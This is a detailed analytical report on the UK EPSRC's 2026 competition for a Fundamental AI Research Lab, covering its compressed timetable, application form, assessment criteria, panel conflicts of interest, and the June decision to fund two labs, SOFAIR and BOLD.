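| Monday 16 March, 4pm | Intent-to-submit survey closes | 14 |
| Tuesday 31 March, 4pm | Bids due | 15 |
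| Thursday 16 and Friday 17 April | Interviews | 16 |
| Friday 1 May | Grants start | 14 |

The UK government did not publicise the call until 4 March, so anyone who learned of it from the press release had 12 days before the survey closed. Teams had 22 working days to write a bid and then, because of Good Friday and Easter Monday, nine working days to prepare for the first interviews. In the call, UKRI promised to confirm interview times by 13 April, three days before the interviews began.

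The survey was the easiest step. UKRI used the answers to plan who would sit on the interview panel. Organisations could withdraw later, so a university with even a slight interest in leading a bid had good reason to complete the survey.

Applicants had to submit bids through UKRI's online Funding Service, and UKRI asked for at least 10 working days to add an organisation that was not yet on it. Most large universities probably had accounts already. Independent institutes became eligible only when EPSRC corrected its rules on 5 March, so one without an account might have waited until 19 March to be added.

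### How Cambridge organised its bid

Because EPSRC let each organisation lead only one bid, a large university first had to decide which of its researchers to include. At Cambridge, ai@cam handled this. C2D3 told interested researchers to email ai@cam by 5pm on Wednesday 11 March with a brief note of their area of focus.

ai@cam was probably looking for people to bring together in a joint bid, because a brief note is not enough to choose between rival plans for a £40 million lab. After the emails arrived, it had two full working days and most of a Monday to complete the survey, and 14 working days to submit the bid. Within those 14 days, the research office had to check the application, and the vice-chancellor or someone of similar rank had to approve a statement of support. If those steps took four days, the team had about two working weeks to write the bid.

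Universities usually allow themselves more time. For Innovate UK's separate "Frontier AI" competition, Oxford Law Faculty's *Innovation UK* asked staff to declare their interest by 8 May for a 10 June deadline. That left 33 days, longer than the whole competition for the lab. Cambridge left itself 20. A law faculty's dates for another scheme are only a rough comparison, but a university that normally works to a timetable like Oxford's could not have kept to it in March.

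### The application form

The text boxes on the form allowed up to 7,550 words in total. Bidders also uploaded a document of up to four pages describing their vision, with an extra page for a work plan, so a complete bid could run to about 10,000 words.

| Part | Limit | What bidders had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 550 words | The project in plain English |
| Vision and approach | Four pages and a one-page work plan | An important research agenda and a workable plan for the first 18 months |
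| Team capability | 2,000 words | World-leading expertise and experience of running large programmes |
| Resources and costs | 1,000 words | Why the lab needed its more expensive items |
| Ethics and responsible research | 500 words | Possible harms and how the team would manage them |
| Training environment | 1,000 words | What students would gain from the lab and who would support them |
| Doctoral students | 500 words and a costing template | How the team would spend the training grant |
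| Work with partners | 1,000 words | How researchers, companies and government would shape the lab together |
| Organisation's support | 1,000 words | What the host would do for the lab |

The summary was partly meant to help EPSRC find suitable experts to assess the bid. UKRI usually publishes these summaries, so bidders had to leave out anything confidential.

#### Vision and approach

The four-page document had to explain the research, why it mattered now, and why it was the kind of work AI companies were not doing. It also had to explain how discoveries would reach users, if possible through open-source release.

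EPSRC wanted the same four pages to include separate plans for bringing institutions together in the first six months, delivering the 18-month grant, and using the time on the AIRR. It also asked for evidence that the lab could attract and keep staff and students, and an explanation of how it would handle risks and avoid falling behind on its spending.

A team that gave half the document to these points had two pages, or a little over 1,000 words, left for its science. That is very little space to persuade a panel that an unfashionable idea could change how everyone builds AI. Ideas that were quick to explain, or that the panel had already come across, were probably easier to argue for.

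#### The team

EPSRC asked for a narrative CV, which describes a team's achievements in prose instead of listing each person's jobs and publications. UKRI's version has four headings:

- new ideas, tools and knowledge
- developing other people and maintaining working relationships
- contributions to the research community
- contributions to users of research and to society

Bidders had 1,500 words for all four, including references, and had to answer for the team as a whole. A team of 15 therefore had 100 words per person. They could use another 500 words to explain circumstances such as career breaks, but not to add achievements.

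This format gives credit for work that a publication list leaves out, such as supervising students or maintaining shared software. It suited a lab whose director would have to manage people as well as do research.

#### Costs, ethics and training

Assessors wanted bidders to justify the larger costs, such as staff, facilities and unusual travel, but did not want a line-by-line budget. Bidders also had to consider how their research could be misused or cause accidental harm, or explain why it raised no such ethical issues.

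Training took up more of the form, with two sections and a spreadsheet. Bidders had to explain what the lab would offer students that UKRI's existing doctoral schemes did not, and how the students would learn as a group. They also had to show that they had enough supervisors and pastoral support for every student, with at least ten expected, even if the lab did not win its second research grant. Without that grant, the rest of the lab might close several years before the students finished.

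#### Partners and the university's support

Bidders could not formally add companies as project partners, so they had to describe their industrial links in the section on work with partners. They also had to say how EPSRC and DSIT would be involved in setting up the lab.

In the statement of support, the host had to explain how it would protect researchers' time for the lab and hire people quickly enough for a grant due to start in a month. EPSRC suggested a "creative approach" to recruitment. Approval at vice-chancellor level made these promises more credible, because a head of department may not be able to release a professor from teaching or speed up the university's hiring.

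Panels had to ignore matched funding, but EPSRC asked how the host's facilities, equipment and services strengthened the application, so a university could gain an advantage by describing a good computing cluster it already owned.

### Mistakes that could sink a bid

EPSRC said it would reject a bid if the vision document was too long, used type smaller than 11-point or had margins narrower than 2cm. The document also had to be a single PDF of no more than 8MB.

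Bidders could include tables in that PDF. A bid could be rejected if its text boxes contained too many images, or any image containing a table or whole sentences. These rules were presumably meant to stop bidders from getting around the word limits. Bidders could link to their references but not to extra material online, and assessors did not have to open any links.

EPSRC said it might reject applications that departed from the guidance in other ways. Applicants could not correct a bid after submitting it, or resubmit one that EPSRC's office had rejected for substantive errors. These rules are common for research grants, but they were riskier here because teams had little time to check their bids and no later round to enter.

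Applicants could use generative AI to prepare their bids, although UKRI advised caution. A chatbot could help a team cut a draft to 500 words or turn 15 CVs into one narrative, but it could also invent a publication.

### Complaints about the timetable

Research Professional News reported criticism that the application window was "excessively compressed", according to *UK Plans £40M State-Backed AI Research Lab to Challenge U.S. and China*, an online news item published by Tech Jacks Solutions in March. The item does not name the critics or give their reasons.

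Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI who now runs research services at the University of Bath, made a fuller case against short deadlines in June, in Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'* (2026). Grainger mainly criticised an Innovate UK competition on offshore wind that was open for three working days, but also named the Fundamental AI Research Lab, whose EPSRC call was open for only a month. Grainger argued that short deadlines are unfair and also reduce the quality of bids, since the best teams and ideas may not be ready in time.

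Grainger attributed the rush to the way government allocates money. UKRI's councils learn their budgets late and do not want to start new programmes before the money is certain. Once it is, they have to move fast, because the Treasury takes back whatever they have not spent by the end of the financial year.

The first part of this explanation fits the lab well, since EPSRC waited for DSIT to confirm its funding before telling universities about the competition. The second part fits less well, because the grants were due to start only a month into the financial year. An autumn start would still have left several months for spending, though the lab would have spent less that year.

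The blog post *Too Fast to Think?*, which matches many of Grainger's comments almost word for word, adds that short calls favour established ideas and existing networks. According to the post, the people who can drop everything to write a bid tend to be senior academics who have benefited from earlier grants.

One of the winners provides some support for this. David Barber told the Gen AI Hub that running the hub had "greatly enhanced" the bid for SOFAIR, and that the hub had created collaborations across the country. Many of the hub's members joined the new lab. A team that had already worked together could start writing sooner than one that was still forming. But EPSRC wanted a lab that could start quickly, so an existing network might have been an advantage under any timetable.

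The timetable was also at odds with EPSRC's own policy. *EDI in our business as usual work*, its document on equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI), commits the council to keeping calls open for at least eight weeks, except when there are urgent business needs or reasons outside its control. EPSRC expected to need some kind of exemption for the lab. In the equality impact assessment, UKRI noted that the 1 May start would require staff to "consider policy exemption sign off", but did not name the policy.

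### What the equality assessment offered carers and religious applicants

The assessment acknowledged that the dates clashed with religious festivals but did not say which ones. Ramadan lasted until about 19 March, covering more than half of the time for writing bids. Passover and Easter both fell between the deadline and the interviews.

Applicants who were pregnant or on parental leave could ask for adjustments. For parents and other carers, the main remedy was to publish the key dates as early as possible, which helps people arrange childcare. However, the call gave only 29 days' notice.

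EPSRC says it publishes these assessments alongside its funding calls. It added this one to the call's web page on 16 March, the day the survey closed. An applicant who read it then and objected to the timetable had little chance of changing it.

### Who heard about the call early

EPSRC told some universities about the competition in the week before the call appeared. These were the universities in its strategic framework, probably meaning its 36 strategic partners.

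The word "framework" may come from an older scheme. In 2017 the University of Southampton described itself as one of 12 universities in an EPSRC Framework Agreement, which provided for regular discussions but no extra money. If EPSRC still used the word for a group like that, even fewer universities got early notice.

The current partnership also offers access more than money. EPSRC gives senior managers at each of the 36 universities a senior EPSRC contact, and it reviews the membership every three years. The University of Huddersfield, one of the smaller partners, says the benefits include regular contact with EPSRC's leaders and invitations to EPSRC's main partner events.

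The notice came between three and seven days before the call opened. A full week's notice would have given a university about 25% more time to prepare its bid, and 50% more before the survey closed. EPSRC did not record how much detail the notice gave. But even knowing only that the call was coming would have let a university choose a director and start approaching specialists, which was valuable because each specialist could join only one team.

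It probably made little difference among the strongest bidders, because most of them would have heard at the same time. Universities outside the group and independent institutes were at a disadvantage, because they had only 26 days after the correction of 5 March.

EPSRC listed the early notice among its measures to give applicants as much warning as possible. A researcher with young children could benefit from it only if they worked at one of the chosen universities. A public announcement in February, with a warning that the funding was not yet certain, would have been fairer. *Too Fast to Think?* recommends this approach for UKRI's calls in general. EPSRC probably knew enough to publish an outline in February, because it had agreed on the stage gate in January.

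### EPSRC's defence

UKRI told Times Higher Education that eight weeks was its standard but that external or strategic factors sometimes required a shorter period. In those cases it expected staff to compensate, for example by announcing a call early or asking applicants for less.

EPSRC's main approach for the lab was to ask bidders for less information, because the stage gate let it postpone the deeper checks on partnerships, responsible research, and equality, diversity and inclusion.

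Bidders did not have to recruit formal project partners, and only the winner would have to write a full proposal for the five-year grant. But the form still had eight assessed parts, including sections on the subjects that EPSRC planned to examine later, and the winner would have to write that proposal while hiring staff and setting up the lab.

A shorter form saves writing time but does little about Grainger's main objection. Teams need as much time to find the right people and agree on an idea for a 10,000-word application as for a 30,000-word one, and they need more if they have not worked together before.

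EPSRC's case also depended on the start date. To give applicants eight weeks and still start the grants on 1 May, it would have had to open the call on 3 February, before it had DSIT's confirmation. If it had kept the actual opening date and the same gaps between the later steps, an eight-week window would have moved the start to 28 May. Applicants lost almost four weeks of preparation to keep the 1 May start, but UKRI did not announce the winners until June. The delay came after the bids were in, so a longer window might have pushed the announcement back further.

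## How the bids were assessed in April 2026

EPSRC planned to choose a winner based on the written bids and one interview with each team on 16 or 17 April. A panel of experts would recommend which bid to fund, and EPSRC would make the final decision. The plan and criteria are in UKRI's call, but the June announcements of the result contain almost nothing about how the assessment went.

### From written bid to decision

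The panel had nine working days to read every application, as little time as the bidders had. In its equality impact assessment, UKRI acknowledged that this was short and said it was designing the process to reduce the work for panellists and staff.

EPSRC could also ask other experts for written reviews if the panel lacked the right knowledge. This was sensible because EPSRC had set no research priorities, so a bid might draw on almost any branch of mathematics or computer science. EPSRC promised to send applicants any reviews before the interview, where they could respond. A team that thought a reviewer had misunderstood its theory would have to explain the mistake there, possibly to people who did not know the subject well.

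Panellists and UKRI staff were to meet at Caxton House in London for the interviews, though panellists could join by video if EPSRC needed this to get a diverse panel. Each bidding team would gather at a place of its choice and join by video.

EPSRC expected each interview team to have four people: the academic lead, the training lead, a senior leader such as a vice-chancellor or pro-vice-chancellor, and one other person. The academic lead would make much of the scientific argument, so a second scientist was an obvious choice for the fourth place. The senior leader could answer for the university's promises. EPSRC also planned to follow up in the interviews on how the university would recruit students fairly and look after them.

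The panel would then make its recommendation. EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* describes the council's usual practice, in which a panel ranks the proposals, EPSRC staff work out how many they can afford, and the panel's chair agrees the list and the cut-off point.

EPSRC gave itself more discretion for the lab. Quality would be "the primary consideration", but EPSRC would also take account of the "strategic context", which it did not define. That could have meant the aims of UKRI's AI strategy, the spread of funding across the country, or overlap with research that UKRI already paid for. A team that the panel ranked first could therefore still lose, although the wording suggests this would be unusual. EPSRC could share bids with DSIT, but the call gave the ministry no formal part in the decision.

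EPSRC also reserved the right to change the process if it received too many bids to manage, but didn't say how. One possibility was to reject some bids based on their written applications and interview the remaining teams. If each interview and the discussion after it took an hour, the panel could have seen perhaps a dozen teams in two days. EPSRC would have had some warning of high numbers from the intent-to-submit survey.

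### The eight criteria

EPSRC called its criteria "weighted" and put them in three ranks:

| Rank | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Primary | Vision and approach; applicant and team capability |
| Secondary major | Host organisation support; training environment |
| Secondary | Work with partners; resources and costs; ethics and responsible research; doctoral students |

Bidders could use the ranks to decide where to put most of their effort. A team with three days left should probably have spent them on its research plan instead of its ethics section. EPSRC also ranked the university's support above the details of the budget.

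EPSRC did not publish numerical weights for the criteria, so bidders could not tell how much more a primary criterion counted than a secondary major one, or whether the two primary criteria counted equally. The call also did not set a minimum standard for each criterion, so it was unclear whether a very poor answer on ethics could rule out an otherwise excellent bid.

A criterion's word limit did not reliably indicate its weight. Costs had the same 1,000-word limit as host support, despite ranking one level lower. EPSRC also labelled the training environment inconsistently, as "secondary major" in the list of criteria but only "secondary" beside the question.

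### An invented example

Suppose two bids are equally good on six of the criteria. Bid A has a brilliant research plan, but its university offers little help. Bid B has a sound plan and a university that promises space, staff and fast recruitment. The bids and the scores below (out of ten) are invented.

| | Vision and approach | Host organisation support |
|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 10 | 4 |
| Bid B | 7 | 9 |

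If a primary criterion has a weight of three and a secondary major one a weight of two, Bid B wins by 39 points to 38. If the primary weight is four, Bid A wins by 48 to 46. Both sets of weights fit what EPSRC published. If the panel used the lower-ranked criteria only to separate bids that were equal on the primary criteria, Bid A would win easily.

The criteria also overlap. Under "vision and approach", EPSRC asked how the research environment would help the work and whether the lab could attract and keep staff. Bid A could therefore lose a point there too for having a weak university, and Bid B would then win under either set of weights. But Bid A's vice-chancellor might make firmer promises at the interview, and if those raised its original host support score from 4 to 5, Bid A would win under both.

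The real panel may not have added up scores like this. EPSRC's call did not specify whether panellists would use a formula or reach an overall judgement through discussion. For bidders, a strong research plan mattered most but might not make up for an unhelpful university.

### A chair from Google DeepMind

When it launched the competition on 4 March, the UK government announced that Raia Hadsell would chair the panel. Hadsell has worked for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research company, since 2014, and was leading its frontier AI work as a vice president of research.

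Hadsell was also one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, who the government says help it realise the benefits of AI for society. The role was a commitment of two days a year from November 2025 to November 2026, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

The University of Cambridge's *Funder Decision Making & Governance* describes EPSRC's panels as typically made up of academics and industry experts. But this competition was unusual because bidders had to show that AI companies were not pursuing the same research.

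That requirement is the best argument for a chair like Hadsell. An all-academic panel might have been impressed by an idea that a company had already tested in private and abandoned, whereas a senior DeepMind researcher was more likely to recognise it. Hadsell would also know what it takes to turn a promising idea into a large working model, which few academics have had the chance to do.

This advantage has limits. Hadsell presumably owed DeepMind a duty of confidentiality and might not have been free to tell the panel what the company was working on. Someone at DeepMind also wouldn't necessarily know what its rivals were doing in private.

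The same requirement raises a concern about judgement. A person who has spent 12 years at one company may come to share its view of which ideas are worth pursuing, and the lab was supposed to back ideas that companies had passed over. An executive might assume a company ignored an approach because it does not work, when the real reason was that it would take too long to pay off. This can happen without self-interest, and academics can have similar blind spots about the methods they built their careers on.

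DeepMind also has commercial interests, because it competes with universities for researchers and might one day use the lab's discoveries, compete with them or help to pay for them. Most of these interests apply to the lab in general and would not obviously give a chair a reason to prefer one university's bid to another's.

A chair from a British university could have had a more direct conflict of interest. An Oxford professor, for example, would have had a tie to both winning bids. EPSRC could have looked for an academic from abroad, but that person would probably have known less about British universities and the government's aims.

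The chair is also only one member of the panel, so the influence of Hadsell's views would have depended on the other members and the discussion.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

UKRI's *Declaration of interests* defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which someone's judgement in one role "is, could be, or is seen to be" affected by another role or relationship. UKRI stresses that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing or mean that an assessor cannot be impartial.

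The guidance gives examples of three kinds:

- **Personal:** the assessor helped to prepare the bid, wrote a letter supporting it, works closely with someone on the team, or has recently been their manager
- **Organisational:** the assessor has a post at an applicant's university, including an honorary one, or receives more than £5,000 a year from it
- **Commercial or financial:** the assessor belongs to an organisation that could benefit financially from the decision, even indirectly, or owns shares in a company that the bid names

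Read literally, the last group could include almost anyone from an AI company who sits on an AI funding panel, since the company might eventually benefit from the research. UKRI doesn't automatically exclude these people. Its staff look at what the assessor has declared, decide whether there is an actual or perceived conflict, and consider how to manage it.

UKRI usually manages a conflict of interest by keeping the assessor away from the bid concerned. It may withhold the papers, change the assessor's role or ask them to leave the room during the discussion. These steps work well when a panellist has a tie to one team, but are less useful when the interest concerns every bid equally, because a chair cannot leave the room for the whole meeting. In that case the main protections are disclosure, the other panellists and the EPSRC official who oversees the meeting.

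EPSRC's *Panel guidance and protocols* adds an "acid test", which is whether a member of the public who knew the facts might reasonably think that private or commercial gain could influence the assessor. Panel members must declare possible conflicts at the start of the meeting. EPSRC records who leaves for which discussion, and may publish this with the outcome. The current guidance dates from 7 May 2026, three weeks after the interviews, so the wording in April may have differed slightly.

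Panellists must also keep the bids confidential, return or destroy their papers and take no advantage of what they learn. This matters when a panellist works for a company in the same field, because the bids contained unpublished research plans.

Bidders could raise a conflict of interest by emailing EPSRC in confidence. UKRI's policy is to avoid using the person concerned if the objection meets its definition of a conflict and a replacement is feasible. The government had named Hadsell almost four weeks before the deadline, so teams had time to object.

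The government disclosed Hadsell's job at DeepMind and role at DSIT from the start. The announcements in March and June do not cover what interests Hadsell or the other panellists declared, or whether anyone left the room. Funders do not normally put such details in a press release, so their absence is not evidence that EPSRC failed to apply its rules.

### The other panellists

The survey answers about planned partners would have helped EPSRC avoid choosing panellists from those organisations. But bidders could change their partners afterwards, so new conflicts of interest could still have appeared when the bids arrived.

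EPSRC also had a target for 30% of panellists to be of the under-represented gender. In the equality impact assessment, UKRI presented this as a target for the lab's own panel, but EPSRC's *Evolving and upholding fairness in peer review* describes it as an aim across all of the council's panels in a financial year. As that document describes the policy, each panel must include both men and women except in rare cases, but a panel with two women among its ten members would not by itself break the policy.

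The same policy requires panel chairs to have experience of EPSRC meetings that rank competing proposals. The government's March announcement did not describe Hadsell's experience of such meetings.

UKRI barred panellists and outside reviewers from using generative AI to write their assessments, even to correct spelling or grammar. Its reason was that these tools might compromise the confidentiality of applicants' ideas. The rule was stricter than the one for bidders, and it left assessors whose first language was not English without a common writing aid.

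### What is on the public record

The UK government and UKRI announced the result on 23 June. They named the winning universities and the labs' directors, but did not give the number of bids, the panel's members, or any scores or ranking. They also did not say whether EPSRC used written reviews or changed the process because of the number of bids. Neither announcement mentions Hadsell, so the public evidence for Hadsell's role as chair comes from March.

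Ministers do not appear to have given Parliament this information either. The survey responses could have shown how many organisations were interested, but UKRI planned to delete them in May. That figure would only have been an upper limit on the number of bids, since some organisations may have withdrawn.

Readers can look for the missing details on EPSRC's online dashboard of funding outcomes. EPSRC says the dashboard shows who sat on each panel and how an application compared with others at the same meeting. In the call for the lab, EPSRC promised to publish the outcomes there, and it last updated the dashboard's spreadsheet on 3 November 2026. The dashboard includes only applications that reached a panel meeting, so it would not count a bid that a team withdrew or EPSRC rejected for breaking the formatting rules.

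UKRI's other public database, Gateway to Research, covers the grants that UKRI awards, so it can show what a winner received but not how many teams lost.

EPSRC's policy is to tell interviewees beforehand who is on the panel and to publish the names within a month of the meeting. The bidders should therefore have known the names by mid-April, and the public by 17 May, more than a month before the government announced the winners. The policy still directs readers to an older website, Grants on the Web, where EPSRC cannot list panels run through its new Funding Service.

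EPSRC normally sends unsuccessful applicants the reviewers' comments but gives panel feedback only in exceptional cases. If it followed that practice here and did not commission written reviews, the losing teams may have learned little more than the public about why they lost.

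## The June 2026 decision to fund two labs

EPSRC had promised a single award and planned to start the grant on 1 May. The government announced two winners on 23 June. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that the date would have been Alan Turing's 114th birthday.

The timetable had allowed two weeks between the last interviews and the start of the grants, but the announcement came 67 days after the last planned interview. In June, neither UKRI nor DSIT gave a reason for the delay. Finding money for a second lab could explain some of it.

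### SOFAIR and BOLD

UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. SOFAIR will look for new designs for AI models. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London. BOLD will look for new ways for AI to learn.

SOFAIR's director, David Barber, is a professor of computer science at UCL and directs the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the Gen AI Hub. Barber works on probabilistic modelling, which deals with how systems should reason under uncertainty. *Why academic AI research is essential*, an interview with Barber, also lists three start-ups Barber co-founded and a post as a distinguished scientist at UiPath, which sells office automation software.

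The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* names Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk, Michael Bronstein and Michael Wooldridge as leading partners in SOFAIR. According to the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab*, the university's researchers come from its School of Informatics, where Mirella Lapata holds a chair in natural language processing.

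BOLD's director, Jakob Foerster, is an associate professor in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* introduces a team that includes Shimon Whiteson and Ani Calinescu from Oxford's computer science department and Antoine Cully, a professor of machine learning and robotics at Imperial. Tim Rocktäschel and Laura Toni of UCL's computer science department are also among the leaders.

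The academic leads at BOLD's three universities plan to run their labs as one. Five existing research groups are joining BOLD, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. SOFAIR has more universities than BOLD and grew partly out of the Gen AI Hub.

The computer science departments at Oxford and UCL have senior people in both labs. EPSRC let each researcher join only one bid, so colleagues in the same department had been competing for what they thought was a single award.

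### Why there were two awards

UKRI explained the second lab in one sentence, saying it recognised "the significant opportunity identified through this programme". The UK government cited "the scale of opportunity for the UK". Both explanations suggest that the funders liked the bids, but they are general enough to fit almost any decision to spend more money.

It is unclear whether the interview panel recommended two labs. The panellists may have found the best two bids too close to separate, in which case funding both was sensible. Or they may have ranked one clearly first, and EPSRC or ministers may have wanted the other as well. EPSRC had reserved the right to consider the "strategic context" in its final decision, so it could have funded both in either case.

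The funders also did not explain why they stopped at two labs or where the extra £20 million came from. The money was probably easy to find, since UKRI described the labs as the first major investment under its AI strategy, and £20 million is a little over 1% of the £1.6 billion that the strategy commits over four years.

Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's executive director for strategy, came closest to giving a fuller account at BOLD's launch event in Oxford, where he called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" that could disrupt the status quo. That helps explain why EPSRC wanted BOLD, though speakers at launch events tend to be generous with praise. It doesn't explain why EPSRC also wanted a second lab, and EPSRC does not seem to have made a similar public comment about SOFAIR's bid.

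Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair, is also a professor in Oxford's statistics department, as Oxford disclosed in its June announcement. UKRI usually keeps an assessor with such a tie away from the bid concerned, but the June announcements do not mention whether Deane took part in the final decision. This is not evidence of favouritism, and many people qualified to run a research council have ties to a leading university. But Oxford belonged to both winning teams, so a sentence on how EPSRC handled her tie would have been useful.

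### How the £60 million divides

UKRI said each lab would get about £8 million at first, with the rest depending on the second assessment. A University of Oxford job advertisement lists BOLD's funding as around £8 million initially and up to £22 million later.

SOFAIR's partners have not given a similar breakdown in their announcements, but if BOLD can receive up to £30 million of the £60 million, the same amount is left for SOFAIR.

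| | One lab, as advertised in March | Each lab, from June | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £7.9 million | About £8 million | About £16 million |
| After the second assessment | Up to £32 million | Up to £22 million | Up to £44 million |
| Total | Up to £40 million | Up to £30 million | Up to £60 million |

Each winner can therefore receive a quarter less than the call advertised. The government committed about £16 million (27%) of the £60 million at the start, compared with about 20% under the original plan.

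The entire cut comes from the second grant, which falls by almost a third to £22 million. Under the original plan, EPSRC's yearly payments for research would have risen from £4 million to £6.4 million. If the second grant still lasts five years, they will rise only to £4.4 million. Each lab now has enough public money to stay at roughly its starting size, but will need other funders to expand.

The universities also have to contribute. If EPSRC pays its usual 80% of costs, a £22 million grant would support £27.5 million of work, and the universities in each lab would have to find the other £5.5 million. A first research grant of the advertised size would add £1.5 million to their share, bringing it to £7 million per lab. Universities would contribute £14 million across both labs, up from £9.5 million for the single lab in the call.

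The cut did not affect doctoral training. Each lab has £2 million for at least ten students, so the minimum total has doubled to 20.

BOLD also appears to have kept the full allowance of computing time for its first 18 months. According to its advertisement, it will have 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over that period, the amount the call offered. The government's announcement gives no figure for SOFAIR. If SOFAIR gets the same, the two labs together will use the equivalent of about 8% of Isambard-AI. It is unclear whether each lab will have 2 million hours a year after the first 18 months.

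Some reports made the awards sound more certain than they were. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* said the government was providing £60 million but did not mention the second assessment. In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba described a lab set up with £30 million of government funding, although little more than a quarter of that was assured on the day of the announcement.

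### Were two labs better than one?

The best argument for two labs is that nobody knows which unconventional idea will work. Suppose a single £40 million lab has a 20% chance of making a discovery that changes how developers build AI. If two such labs worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 36%. Even if smaller budgets reduced each lab's chance to 15%, the combined chance would be about 28%. Each lab's chance would have to fall below about 11% before the pair did worse than the single lab.

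These numbers are invented, and they overstate the advantage of funding two labs. Two labs cost £20 million more than one, so a fairer comparison is with a single £60 million lab, which might have had better odds than 20%. The labs are also not fully independent, because both aim to develop AI that needs less computing power. If computing became so cheap that efficiency hardly mattered, both would lose some of their purpose.

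The two labs are still trying to improve different things. SOFAIR could find a better model design that developers train in the usual way, while BOLD could find a better way to train models of the usual design. If one lab's approach failed, the other's might still work. Funding both also lets EPSRC compare the two when it decides how much more to spend.

One argument for a single lab is the "critical mass" that EPSRC originally wanted. Two labs need two directors, management teams and advisory boards, which leaves less of the money for research. They will also recruit from the same small group of people, sometimes for posts at the same university. UKRI's board had worried in March about fragmented effort in AI, and splitting UKRI's largest new project in two does not obviously reduce that fragmentation.

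The loss of scale may matter less than it seems, because neither team is starting from nothing. According to Oxford's advertisement, BOLD will bring together more than 80 researchers. Divided among 80 people, £4.4 million a year is £55,000 each, which is less than the lowest salary BOLD is offering its new fellows (£65,336) and has to cover every other cost too. Many of those researchers must therefore rely on other grants or university posts, so a lab that gets a quarter less government money need not be a quarter smaller. That money can pay for some new staff and help existing groups work together.

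Funding two labs was reasonable on scientific grounds but less fair as a way to run a competition. The UKRI call promised only one award, so a university that thought it could come second but not first had good reason to stay out. Others may have joined a larger team because they saw no room for two winners. Neither group could enter again on the new terms.

The teams that did bid had less to complain about, since a second award improved everyone's chances. The winners could also keep most of their plans, because they had needed a detailed delivery plan only for the first 18 months, and the money for that period was almost unchanged. EPSRC could have avoided the problem by saying in March that it might fund more than one lab if the bids were good enough and more money became available.

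### Five universities

All the named members of the two labs are in London, Oxford, Cambridge or Edinburgh, so none is in Wales, Northern Ireland, the Midlands or the north of England. BOLD will use a supercomputer in Bristol, but the University of Bristol is not a named member of either lab.

Funding a second lab did little to spread the money to more universities, because Oxford and UCL are in both. SOFAIR also includes Cambridge and Edinburgh, and BOLD also includes Imperial. The second award therefore added one university if SOFAIR is counted as the first, or two if BOLD is.

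Because of the lab's national role, EPSRC had asked bidders to show how they would work with people and organisations "across all parts of the UK". But a lab could meet this condition by running workshops in Cardiff or working with a company in Leeds, without sending either city any of the grant. UKRI entered "n/a" under geographical location in its equality impact assessment, so it did not use the assessment to examine how the competition might affect different parts of the country.

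Ministers were making broader promises about regional funding at the time. In a written answer on 16 June, a week before the announcement, DSIT said that research had historically clustered in the Greater South East of England but that this was changing. It said UKRI made half of its investment outside that region in 2023/24 (UK Parliament, 2026). Edinburgh is the only member of the new labs outside the Greater South East, which includes London, Oxford and Cambridge.

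The June announcements do not give each university's share. If SOFAIR divided its £30 million equally among its four members, Edinburgh would get £7.5 million, or one-eighth of the £60 million. Edinburgh's actual share could be lower, because SOFAIR plans to base its PhD students at UCL, with long visits to the other universities.

The issue had come up in Parliament in June 2025, when DSIT was asked whether it planned to increase funding for AI research at universities in the north of England (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister, Feryal Clark, pointed to the £86 billion that the government had committed to research and innovation across the country over four years. Two labs worth £60 million make almost no difference to that total, but they matter more within AI, where a large grant can attract researchers and company money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

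There are good reasons to concentrate the money at these universities. A lab that has to start quickly needs people who can already do the work, and these universities have many of them. Spreading £60 million across 15 universities might have produced many small projects instead of a lab. EPSRC may also have received few strong bids from other regions, or it may have rejected good ones. It did not name the unsuccessful bidders in June, so there is no way to tell.

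EPSRC expects the labs to add partners for the second assessment, so it can ask for wider membership then. But each lab now has less money to share than the call advertised, so new partners may get access to the research and researchers without much funding.

### Reactions

Most people who commented publicly had a stake in the result. Barber called SOFAIR "the missing piece in the UK AI ecosystem". Lapata welcomed the chance to rethink AI from first principles, and Rocktäschel said BOLD would give academics the resources to reinvent the technology. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs Oxford's AI research initiative, saw the university's place in both labs as a sign of how well it could connect its expertise. A researcher at a university outside the two labs might see it as evidence of the concentration problem.

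Support also came from companies, but mostly ones with links to BOLD. Iain Dunning, head of AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, called BOLD's research agenda "valuable and essential for advancing the field". Oxford describes the firm as one of BOLD's allies, but his comment still suggests that at least one company outside the main AI labs sees a use for the work.

No unsuccessful bidder appears to have spoken publicly about the decision. Losing teams may not want to criticise a funder they will soon apply to again, and some may have thought the result was fair. They are best placed to say whether they would have bid differently had they known there would be two awards instead of one.

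## What the two winning teams plan to research

SOFAIR wants to design AI models that can run on ordinary hardware, and BOLD wants to find new ways for AI to learn. Neither team appears to have published its bid, and UKRI's Gateway to Research database does not seem to include a summary of either. The best guides to their plans are the funders' and universities' announcements, which describe broad aims but few experiments. BOLD's ideas are easier to judge because two of its leaders had already published a detailed paper on one of them.

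### Why SOFAIR wants an alternative to the transformer

SOFAIR argues that most AI models share a small number of designs, and that these need too much computing power. The most important is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all use it, according to Imperial College London's *Efficient embedded transformer neural networks for science and beyond*, which describes a project to shrink transformer models.

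The central step in a transformer is self-attention. For each word in a text, the model calculates how relevant every other word is and draws information from the most relevant ones. In "The nurse phoned the patient because she had missed her appointment", this helps the model connect "she" with the patient.

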